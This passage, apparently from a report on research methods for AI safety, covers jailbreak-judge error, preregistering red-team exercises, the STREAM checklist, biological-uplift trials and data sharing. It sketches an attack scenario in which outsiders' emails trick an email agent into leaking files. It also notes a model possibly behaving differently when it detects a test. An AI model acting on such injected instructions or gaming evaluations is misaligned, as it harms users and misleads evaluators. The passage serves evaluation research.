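| Language model with written criteria | The answer is specific and convincing, and not a refusal | 2.7% |

This was the strongest of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the weakest according to the third. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. That makes the 96% figure hard to believe, but it doesn't prove that the 2.7% figure is right, because the researchers had no human verdicts on individual answers to check the judges against.

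A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that gives 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of being marked as jailbroken at least once.

A judge can make one model look safer than another even when its overall accuracy is the same on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models actually comply half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On one model, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, so the reported success rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. On the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. They want researchers to report the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack. Nguyen and colleagues add that teams should match the number of answers each attack may use, although attacks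 limited to the same number of answers can still require different amounts of computation, because some need hundreds of computing steps to prepare one prompt.

### What a red team can fix in advance

Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 AI red-teamers for *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a poster presented at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference. The interviewees largely agreed that it is essential to report the threat model (who the attacker is and what that attacker can do), details of the method, the harms elicited, and information that helps someone fix the problem. The researchers found that reporting is still inconsistent, partly because each exercise depends so much on the organisation that runs it.

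Published reports often omit details of their methods. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that companies almost never publish the protocol behind claims such as "an external red team found no uplift above the threshold", or their reason for choosing the threshold. This is a judgement in a position paper, not a count of reports, but Vaccaro and colleagues similarly complain that red-team reports rarely include a baseline, such as what the testers could have found with a search engine.

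A red team can't register its attacks, since it has yet to invent most of them, but it can register the conditions under which it will look for them. Suppose a team wants to know whether an outsider can trick an AI agent that manages someone's email into leaking private files:

| Element | Fixed before testing | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider who can send the user emails but cannot see the agent's instructions | What the emails contain |
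| Testers | Six people with at least two years of security testing | Who pursues which idea |
| Budget | 40 hours per tester, with a log of every attempt | How testers divide their time |
| Success criterion | The agent sends any of 20 marked files to an outside address | Other harms that testers notice, which they report separately |
| Stopping rule | Testing ends when the hours run out, even if an attack succeeds on the first day | When to abandon an idea |

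A public entry like this would reveal little to an attacker because it omits the attacks themselves. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists insights from adversarial testing among the details that evaluators may need to withhold.

The log matters because it records the number of failures. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because earlier teams had not saved enough detail to recalculate the rates in a comparable way.

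Once the search ends, the team could stop changing its best attack and try it once on each of 200 new inboxes. The share of inboxes that leak a file is an estimate of how often that attack works, with a sample size and a margin of error. The inboxes have to be new, because the team chose the attack for its success on the old ones, and some of that success was probably luck. Trialists separate exploratory from confirmatory work in the same way, but in red-teaming the exploratory work is usually more valuable.

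A company could still register a weak search, such as one afternoon of testing by two people. Registration would not prevent this, but readers would know that finding no problems in such a search was weak evidence of safety.

Expert red-teaming can have a threshold too. When staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days testing what Claude Opus 4 could contribute to a biological weapon, Anthropic set no fixed threshold and asked for a written assessment. A year later, the company asked over a dozen experts to score a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, from 0 to 4 on how much it would help an attacker. Anthropic treated a median score of 2 as a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons. For novel weapons, the threshold was a score of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and at least three experts in total. The median score was 2, and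 no expert gave a 4.

The scores are still opinions. Several experts thought the model helped most in subjects the user knew least, and one warned that this might be because people miss errors outside their own field. But readers can see which scores would have been cause for concern, which they couldn't do with the written assessment.

### STREAM and the reports of spring 2025

Apart from red-teaming, much of a model report usually consists of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that the developer gives to the model and scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Like CONSORT, it covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests.

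The checklist has 28 items in six groups:

| Group | Example of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
| Construction and grading | How many questions there were, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | Which model version the team tested, with which safeguards, and how it got the model to do its best |
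| Performance | The average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | How human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation | What evidence would have overturned the conclusion, and whether the developer had preregistered it |

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers scored the report independently. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. They had helped to write STREAM, so this was not a fully independent test of whether its items are the right ones. They also chose unusually detailed reports, so the typical report of the time was probably worse.

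Some items are alternatives to one another, so the total is 23. For 16 of these, at least one company met the item at least partly for at least one benchmark. No single benchmark met nearly that many. The best-documented one in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 applicable items at least partly, and the best-documented one in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

The omissions could mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later used a harder format, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three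 of the six tests and about the same on the others, although the experts had taken one of the tests in the harder format.

Every report failed to meet the same seven items. Most importantly, no company had specified which results would overturn its conclusion about what its model could do.

Anthropic's report sets many thresholds. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would rule out the level of ability that calls for stricter safeguards, and a score above 80% would indicate that the model had reached it. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, which suggested danger, and 72% on the other, which was inconclusive. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, which was reassuring because it was well below the threshold of 27. When tests disagree like this, a threshold for each one does not settle the overall conclusion unless the company has also decided how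 to combine the results.

STREAM's first version and the audit both leave out red-teaming and human uplift trials, although an appendix to STREAM gives some preliminary guidance on uplift. They therefore exclude the evidence that bears most directly on what people could do with a model. There was little of this evidence to audit, however. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found an uplift trial at only one of seven companies, Anthropic (*Indicator Human uplift trials*, 2025).

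### A trial with a number attached

To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic recruited groups of eight to ten people and gave them up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. A second group also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, and a third had a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

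The company measured uplift as the average score with AI divided by the average score without it. According to its threat analysis, uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. The company was deciding whether to release the model under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
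| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Both results were below 2.8, but Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 was too close to the threshold to rule out the higher risk and applied the stricter safeguards. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company as calling this "a precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 without the stricter safeguards.

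Anthropic's override agrees with a better rule that the company could have written down beforehand, even though a threshold might seem worthless if a company can override it. That rule would accept the risk only when the whole 95% confidence interval for uplift lay below 2.8. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the interval runs from about 1.8 to 3.6 for Claude Opus 4 and from about 1.2 to 2.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. The rule would therefore have called for stricter safeguards on Opus 4 but not on Sonnet 4, which is what Anthropic did.

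Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis, called equivalence testing, for any claim of safety. It requires researchers to show that the effect lies within limits they set beforehand, so a small or noisy trial can't support a safety claim just by finding no significant effect. If the ± figures are instead standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each average, the interval for Claude Opus 4 runs from about 0.8 to 7.6, and the trial could have ruled out very little.

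The upper threshold is flawed in a different way because no model could have reached an uplift of 5. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score of 100% would have been an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible gain was 75. Checking the rule against a few possible control scores before the trial would have revealed the problem.

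Dividing by the control score also makes the result depend heavily on a few people. If the control group had averaged 20%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 3.15, above the threshold. With eight to ten people in the group, two or three weaker plans could lower the average that much.

Anthropic published the thresholds in the same document as the results, so outsiders can't verify which came first. Deloitte had also updated its marking rubric since the previous round of testing, and it rescored an earlier model under the new version to keep the comparison fair. That was good practice, but a change of rubric can move a score across a line. A dated entry for this trial would have needed only a few commitments:

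| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Average rubric score with AI, divided by the average without it |
| Rubric | Current version, lodged privately with an outside body |
| Standard safeguards | The whole 95% interval lies below 2.8 |
| Stricter safeguards | Any other result |
| Check on the rule | The thresholds are reachable for control scores between 5% and 35% |
| Departures | Allowed, if the company publishes its reasons with the results |

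With this check, Anthropic would have had to change or drop the upper threshold, because even a perfect score is an uplift of only 2.9× when the control group averages 35%.

A written plan is also a poor guide to what someone could do in a laboratory, as Anthropic acknowledges. Any threshold for a written test needs an argument linking the score to real attacks. Anthropic says its thresholds of 2.8 and 5 come from its threat analysis, but does not explain how it derived them.

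### From thresholds to judgement

Anthropic's later trials are more detailed. In April 2026, for Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience to spend up to 16 hours writing a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, each enough to make the procedure fail. Anthropic would consider the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

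| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (an earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The result was far from 1.8, and the group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. The trial also tested the AI alone, a comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for and few studies include. The AI alone did about as well as the biologists using it, so their expertise may have added little.

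Unlike the earlier ratio, this benchmark doesn't depend on a noisy control score, and a model could reach it. However, it no longer measures uplift. If biologists averaged 1.5 failures without any AI, a model that gave no help would still meet the benchmark. The table also shows how uncertain the results of such small trials are, since people with the newer Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 groups had four days to finish their 16 hours of work and the other groups had three.

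Because these trials take time, Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview and relied on automated tests to argue that the final version was comparable. Before such a trial, a company could register how large a difference on those tests would require a new trial.

In a second trial, which had no control group, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic would have counted any plan as notable if graders found it credible, substantially improved by the model, and distinguishable from the results with earlier models, but no plan met all three criteria.

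The biggest change was in how test results inform decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy for managing catastrophic risks, and its reports now place less emphasis on tests that rule a level of danger in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk. Mythos Preview exceeded the benchmarks on both long virology tasks, with 81% and 94%, and scored more than twice the expert average on the practical virology test. Anthropic still found it hard to say whether the model could significantly help people make known weapons, but applied strong safeguards anyway.

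Newer models exceed so many of the old thresholds that exceeding them no longer separates a dangerous model from a merely good one, and a written test is too weak a proxy to base a release decision on alone. These are good reasons to rely less on single thresholds, but judgement is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic concedes that its assessments increasingly rest on subjective judgements. In June 2026, it described its conclusion that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

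Outside reviewers met the same difficulty with the next version that September. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on LessWrong, agrees that the model probably remained below Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but points out that this conclusion depended mostly on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that only three had assessed chemical weapons. Anthropic had also disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had given other organisations access to the model to study other risks. The reviewers could evaluate the reasoning in the report but not the plans, scores and comments behind it.

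The problem affects more than one company. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that OpenAI make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable.

A company can commit to a response before testing begins and still leave room for judgement. It could name the result that would by default lead it to delay a release or add safeguards, and promise to publish its reasons if it decides otherwise. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic could have committed in its entry to withhold the model from general release until an outside body had reviewed the evidence if the average fell below 1.8 critical failures. Anthropic called such a result "notable", a label that doesn't specify what it would have done in response.

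## Sharing data and letting others check it

A registered threshold would not have given the outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 the evidence they lacked. Readers can use a registry entry to check whether a team kept to its plan, but they need the data to check whether the team calculated its result correctly and whether another sensible calculation would have given a different answer.

### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

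Researchers often use the word "replication" for any of three different checks. A result is reproducible if running the same analysis on the same data produces it again. It is robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar answer, and replicable if a new study of the same question, usually with new participants, gives a similar answer.

In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, someone checking reproducibility would recount how many judges ended with the right answer. Someone checking robustness might compare debate with consultancy by final accuracy instead of the change in accuracy, and would no longer find a significant difference. A replication would need new judges.

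A study can pass one check and fail another. If a team happened to recruit unusually careful people, others could reproduce its figures from its data, but a second team that repeated the experiment with ordinary participants might find no effect.

### Testing published findings

In April 2026, *Nature* published three large studies of the social and behavioural sciences, one for each check. They came from SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme drew on 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

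| Check | Data | Analysis | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Same | Same | 143 papers | 54% matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness | Same | Different | 100 papers, 504 reanalyses | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion |
| Replicability | New | As close as practical | 164 papers | 49% showed a significant effect with the same pattern |

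The main obstacle to the first check was getting the data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, searched for the data behind 600 papers and emailed the authors when they could not find it. They obtained the data for only 24% of the papers.

When authors had shared both their data and code, analysts reproduced 91% of papers at least approximately, meaning that effects came within 15% of the published figures and p-values within 0.05. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census, they reproduced only 38%. A failed reproduction does not prove that the paper was wrong, because the analyst may have made a mistake or the paper may have left out a step.

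In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) chose one claim from each of 100 studies. They gave each study's data to at least five analysts, who each tested the claim in the way they thought best. Of the reanalyses, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

All the analysts supported the original claim in only 34% of the studies. This is much lower than the 74% in the table because a single dissenter is enough to exclude a study from this count. If five analysts each had a 74% chance of supporting the original claim, all five would do so about 22% of the time.

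The analysts differed more on the size of an effect than on whether it existed. Only 57% of comparable results came within 0.2 standard deviations of the original. A shift of 0.2 would be at least half the effect that Kelly and colleagues advise AI trials to plan for. Experiments held up better than observational studies, which is encouraging for human-AI trials. But reanalysts can only vary the choices that come after data collection, so they cannot find out what would have happened with a different prompt or a different set of planted errors.

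The third check was the hardest to pass. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers, using either new data or existing data that the original studies had not used. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, yet only about half succeeded, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

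Some of this fall was inevitable because the team repeated only positive results, which are more likely to have been inflated by luck. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%, so anyone who repeats an oversight experiment should register a definition before starting.

Most of these papers predate the recent push for openness in their fields, and all of them predate ChatGPT. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* cites an average success rate of 50% in an attempt to reproduce the 30 most cited AI studies.

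### Journals that require data

Miske and colleagues also compared journals with different policies:

| What the journal required | Papers with data available | Tested papers that reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 16.0% | 40.3% |
| Data | 87.5% | 70.5% |
| Data and code | 66.2% | 71.9% |
| Data and code, with the journal's own check | 100.0% | 65.0% |

The policies plausibly explain much of the first column, since they require data sharing. The second column is weaker evidence. Miske and colleagues had not planned the comparison and call the difference in precise reproducibility "only suggestive" (p = 0.023). In addition, 78% of the economics and political science journals had at least one of the policies in 2018, compared with 7% of the others, so the habits of those two fields could account for some of the difference.

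Kelly and colleagues cite this study as showing that data-sharing requirements are "empirically supported interventions". That overstates the evidence on reproducibility, because nobody has shown that the requirements caused the better results.

Sharing also doesn't make a finding robust. In a separate *Nature* paper, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) examined 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals that require both data and code. They reproduced more than 85% of the claims, but when they tried other analyses, only 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. The team could identify the other 28% because the journals required data and code.

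### Medical data and controlled access

Medical researchers have a stronger reason than most to keep data private, because a trial's records describe people's illnesses. Since July 2018, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has required reports of clinical trials to include a data sharing statement. Authors must state whether they will share data on individual participants and, if so, which data, when and with whom, but they are allowed to share none.

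Such statements are easier to obtain than data, as COMPare's request to Gilead showed. Miske and colleagues cite surveys in biomedicine and other fields in which data were available for well under half of papers, and sometimes for fewer than one in ten. These surveys measured availability in general, so they do not show how often authors break a written promise to share.

Drug regulators can insist on seeing trial data. When a company seeks approval for a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely obtains the data on each patient and repeats the analyses, according to *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*. In one prominent case, a journal article used results from the first six months of a trial to report that the painkiller celecoxib caused less major bleeding than similar drugs. Regulators analysed the one-year outcomes that the protocol had specified and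 could not confirm the benefit. Trials that academics start themselves usually don't get this kind of check.

Outside researchers can apply for data from many trials through an intermediary. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project and Vivli, a nonprofit platform, give access to records on individual participants. Applicants describe their planned research and sign a data use agreement. They often analyze the data on a secure server, from which they can take away results but not patient records. At YODA, the university decides on requests, so a company that has handed over its data cannot turn away a critic. AI researchers could use the same arrangement for material that is too sensitive to post online but safe to show to vetted people.

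### What an AI study could release

The reasons for withholding material differ from one part of a study to another:

| Material | What others could check | Main reasons to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Task items and answer key | Whether the "wrong" answers were really wrong | Dangerous content; leaks into training data |
| Chat transcripts | What people asked and what the AI told them | Privacy; dangerous content |
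| Each person's results | Averages, exclusions and p-values | Privacy |
| Analysis code | Mistakes in the calculations | Rarely any |
| Model version, prompts and settings | What participants actually used | Commercial secrecy; ways around safeguards |

Records of individual decisions usually carry the least risk and allow the most checking. In the imagined oversight experiment, 400 people each judge 60 answers, so the team could publish a file of 24,000 decisions. Each row would give the participant's randomly assigned number, the experimental arm, the answer's number, the decision and the time it took. Nobody could recognise a participant from this file, as long as the team removed the recruitment website's account numbers.

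The Cambridge laboratory trial is a harder case because participants might recognise one another by age, degree and attendance record. The team could group ages into bands or leave such details out. Miske and colleagues describe other options for sensitive data, such as a secure data centre or a synthetic dataset of invented records that give the same statistical results as the real ones.

Transcripts take more work to share because what people type can include names, employers and health problems. The team has to use the consent form to ask for permission to share them, since it may be unable to reach participants later. Someone then has to read every conversation to find these details. At five minutes each, 400 conversations would take about 33 hours.

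That work can be worthwhile, since transcripts helped both Recchia's team and Rodriguez's team explain the scores. The imagined oversight team can avoid it because it saved the AI's answers in advance and its participants never chat with the model.

Publishing test questions can also make a test less useful for later models. Developers train new models on text from the internet, so one may have seen the questions and their answers. Its score would then be a poor measure of how it handles unfamiliar questions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends keeping part of any test set private. That part may have to be large, because a developer can use the published questions to generate many similar ones for training.

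A leak after an oversight experiment has finished can only spoil the questions for a future study, because participants have already made their decisions. In that future study, a newer model might no longer make the same errors, and participants might find the answer key online. The imagined team could publish 400 of its 600 answers and save the other 200 for a follow-up. It could still release every decision about those 200, identifying each answer by number, so that others could repeat the whole analysis without seeing the text.

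A company may have commercial reasons for secrecy when it tests an unreleased model or wants to protect the hidden instructions in its product. A university team that wrote its own prompt and used a publicly available model has no such secret to protect, and it has more reason to share its prompts and settings because outsiders cannot inspect the inside of a commercial model. Kelly and colleagues point out that checking a study of a closed model depends on logs, prompts and metadata.

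In ordinary oversight experiments, researchers have reason to edit the data to protect privacy and to hold back some questions to prevent leakage, but neither concern justifies withholding the whole dataset. Dangerous content and commercial secrecy are seldom issues when people are checking answers about law or history.

### Proposals for partial access

Some studies do contain material that the public should not see. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, accept such studies but limit what they may claim:

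| Access | Who can examine the evidence | What the paper may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Whatever the evidence would ordinarily support |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong conclusion, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the team | Background only, and no claim that a model is safe to release |

The proposal covers papers that argue a powerful model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. Authors list each safety claim separately, with the evidence behind it and the access they can offer. A paper can therefore make one claim at full strength and present another as background.

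For the most sensitive material, a panel of five to seven people would examine the evidence and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that this would take the panel a total of 40 to 60 hours per paper, and they suggest starting with at most five papers a year.

Their worked example is an invented paper claiming that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts about weapons. The panel sees the prompts, the scoring rules and the scores, and can use the model. Its public statement accepts the claim but adds three caveats. The AI that graded the answers disagreed with the human majority on about 8% of a sample, and the paper did not allow for this when comparing the result with the threshold. The paper also did not test the model as an agent, or examine whether it behaved differently because it detected the test. A reader with only the paper's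 summary, and not the sample, could not have found the grading problem.

Linking a claim to the available evidence makes sense, because a result based on secret evidence may be true but readers have to take the authors' word for it. Under this rule, though, restricted evidence cannot support a claim that a model has crossed a danger threshold or a claim that it has stayed below one. This is awkward for warnings, which deserve attention even if nobody outside can examine the evidence, because companies usually have more to gain from exaggerating a model's safety than its danger.

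*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for the field that includes four levels of disclosure. At the first level, the research team publishes everything. At the second, it removes dangerous prompts, attack details or the model's weights and publishes the rest. At the third, it shares the sensitive material with vetted outsiders. At the fourth, it delays release, announcing at once what it is withholding and why, and publishes the material when the risk has fallen.

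Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols, side effects and analysis plans. The public needs that evidence to judge whether a drug works, and can do so without knowing how it is made.

He also specifies that a committee should approve restrictions, including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert in the subject. The committee would record who could misuse the material, how much harm that could do, whether redaction would be enough, which level of disclosure applies, and when to reconsider. A public log would list the members' names and the review date, and anyone could challenge the decision before a new committee.

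This is more accountable than a note saying "withheld for security reasons", but the lead researcher sits on the committee and has an interest in the outcome. When the subject involves proprietary knowledge, a company can also use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, although major safety claims still need a named external reviewer.

The guidance from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada favours openness by default, with the level of detail depending on who needs it. The public should learn enough to understand a result, while governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material. A developer may need the full description of a weakness to fix it. When evaluators withhold a dangerous dataset, the guidance recommends that they explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps add some invented examples. Readers could then judge whether the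 test was sensible without seeing the real questions.

### A harmless study and a dangerous one

We can apply these proposals to two hypothetical studies. The harmless one is the oversight experiment with 400 people. In the dangerous one, 60 novices each write a plan for obtaining a deadly virus, half of them with a model whose safeguards the developer has removed. Experts then mark each plan out of 100.

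| Material | Harmless study | Dangerous study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Public, apart from the 200 saved answers | Vetted reviewers; the public learns how the team developed them |
| What participants wrote | Nothing beyond their decisions | Vetted reviewers |
| Marking scheme | Public answer key for the 400 published answers | Vetted reviewers; the number of criteria is public |
| Individual results | Public | Public scores, without the plans |
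| Analysis code | Public | Public |
| Model | Version, prompts and settings are public | Version and the removal of safeguards are public; the method is not |

Researchers can release much of the material from even the dangerous study. A list of 60 scores, each marked "with AI" or "without AI", would not help anyone make a weapon, but together with the code it would let anyone repeat the main analysis and try alternatives.

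Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 produced at most 30 individual scores. A list of them would have settled what the trial's plus-or-minus figures meant, and therefore how much risk the trial could rule out.

The scores don't show whether the experts marked the plans correctly or whether a high-scoring plan would work; only people who see the plans can judge that. Under the proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues, the team could state the difference in scores at full strength because the evidence for it is public. The paper could claim that the model remains below a danger threshold only if the confidential review supported it. Vishwarupe and colleagues give live tests of weapons uplift as an example of evidence that even a confidential panel may be unable to examine, so some papers could not make that claim.

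Navaie's delayed release would not help much here. A developer can fix a jailbreak, and a company secret loses its value when the product is withdrawn, but instructions for obtaining a virus may stay dangerous for decades. The committee might review the restriction every few years and never lift it.

For the harmless study, all three proposals support public release, but they differ on what else the team should do. The rules of Vishwarupe and colleagues would apply if the paper concluded from a ten-point rise in the catch rate that human oversight is good enough for deployment, but not if it only reported the rise.

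Navaie also sets requirements according to the claim. A study meant to guide further research needs a registration or analysis plan, full reporting of null results, and materials that others could use to repeat it. For a claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure, he also wants an independent replication or an outside attempt to break the result. Repeating Recchia's second study at the same size, for example, would cost about $89,000 in basic pay for participants. That expense would be hard to justify for every oversight experiment, but reasonable for one that a regulator plans to rely on.

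Repeating the dangerous trial would be harder, because the second team would also need the model without its safeguards. Once the developer withdraws the model, nobody else can repeat the trial exactly, and only the saved transcripts, plans and scores are left to check.

### How often anyone checks

Navaie has also begun to measure how common independent checking is in alignment research. In a pilot, he coded ten papers. Four were about training models with human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about the inner workings of models, and one about robustness to unusual inputs. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim.

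Finding no cases in ten papers is compatible with a true rate of up to 27.8%, the top of the 95% confidence interval. Navaie argues that this shows the practice cannot be common. But the interval accounts only for chance in which papers he sampled. He coded all ten himself, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed, and a paper cannot cite another team's replication done after it was published. The pilot shows that these papers were published without an outside check, but not whether anyone checked them later.

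Only one of the ten papers met his standard for transparency, though nine discussed their limitations. His registered plan for the full study calls for at least 30 papers and a second coder. The plan has no separate category for oversight experiments or uplift trials, so even the finished study may not show how often other teams check these kinds of study.

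## Who could require registration and check it

In medicine, several bodies can act against a researcher who skips registration or hides a result. Journal editors have refused unregistered trials since 2005, but they see a paper only after the trial ends. Ethics boards can withhold approval before a trial starts, funders can withhold money, and a 2007 US law allows fines. AI safety research has similar institutions, so medicine's record is a guide to what they might achieve.

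### Ethics boards and funders in medicine

An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews a study's plan to protect participants. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of ethics for medical research, has called for registration since 2008 and for reporting results since 2013, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. A board could enforce registration by refusing to approve an unregistered trial.

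Few American universities require this. Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, surveyed 162 academic institutions in 2023. About 74% had a clinical trial registration policy, compared with 43% in a survey about six years earlier. Some of the rise may reflect who replied, since about a third of the institutions invited from the earlier survey did not answer. Of those with a policy, only 13% required registration before ethics approval, 30% before the first participant enrolled, and 28% within 21 days after enrolment began.

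Paying someone to manage registration seems to improve compliance. The Medical University of South Carolina reported a 98% increase in compliance within a year of hiring a full-time administrator and adding registration steps to its ethics review. It also made other changes, so the increase may not be due to either of these.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has had a policy on registering trials and reporting their results since 2017. In 2022, government auditors concluded that NIH had not ensured that all the trials it funded complied with federal reporting rules. According to Keyes and colleagues, NIH has since sent more than 300 letters to institutions about possible violations. If a trial has to report its results solely because of a grant condition, only NIH can enforce the requirement, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no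 power to do so.

### A law without fines

The 2007 law covers many trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices, but not the earliest stages of testing. The sponsor or lead researcher must register a trial within 21 days of the first participant joining, which is looser than the editors' rule. They must also generally post summary results within a year of the trial's main completion date.

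To enforce the law, FDA first sends a warning letter called a pre-notice. If the recipient does not fix the problem, FDA can issue a public notice of noncompliance, which gives the recipient 30 days to act before a possible fine. The law firm McDermott's article *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* gives the maximum fine as $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, and adds that the government can withhold federal grants. Keyes and colleagues put the fine, adjusted for inflation, at $14,724 per study per day. At that rate, a year's delay on one study could cost a sponsor about $5.4 million.

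| Measure | Record |
|---|---|
| Overdue trials very likely covered by the law that have no results posted | 29.6% |
| Companies and researchers sent reminders on 30 March 2026 | More than 2,200 |
| Pre-notices, 2013 to April 2026 | 232 |
| Public notices, April 2021 to October 2026 | At least 10 |
| Fines listed as of July 2026 | None |

The first two figures come from FDA, which published its estimate of missing results when it announced the reminders. The number of pre-notices comes from FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The table of enforcement actions on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists eight public notices and no fines, and *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more notices from October.

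In 2023 a campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, asked FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year. FDA has sent fewer than 250 in total over 13 years. FDA (2024) declined to set a quota. No software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff have to read confidential documents to find out. To impose a fine, FDA must assemble evidence and witnesses, and the sponsor can ask for a hearing and then appeal twice.

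FDA also said that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few violations. That is hard to reconcile with its later figure of 29.6%, unless the sponsors it inspects are better than average at reporting results.

The few notices FDA has sent seem to have worked. Acceleron Pharma, the first company to receive one, had not replied to an earlier letter. It posted its negative results within a day of receiving the notice, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. All five recipients up to December 2023 had resolved the problem. Five cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that results go unreported more because checks are rare than because anyone openly defies the rules.

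Outsiders do some of the checking. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* tracks compliance trial by trial because FDA does not do so publicly. The news site STAT named 40 institutions and published their compliance records, and a follow-up in 2020 found that compliance had improved greatly at the same institutions. Detailed federal rules also took effect in 2017, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to publicity.

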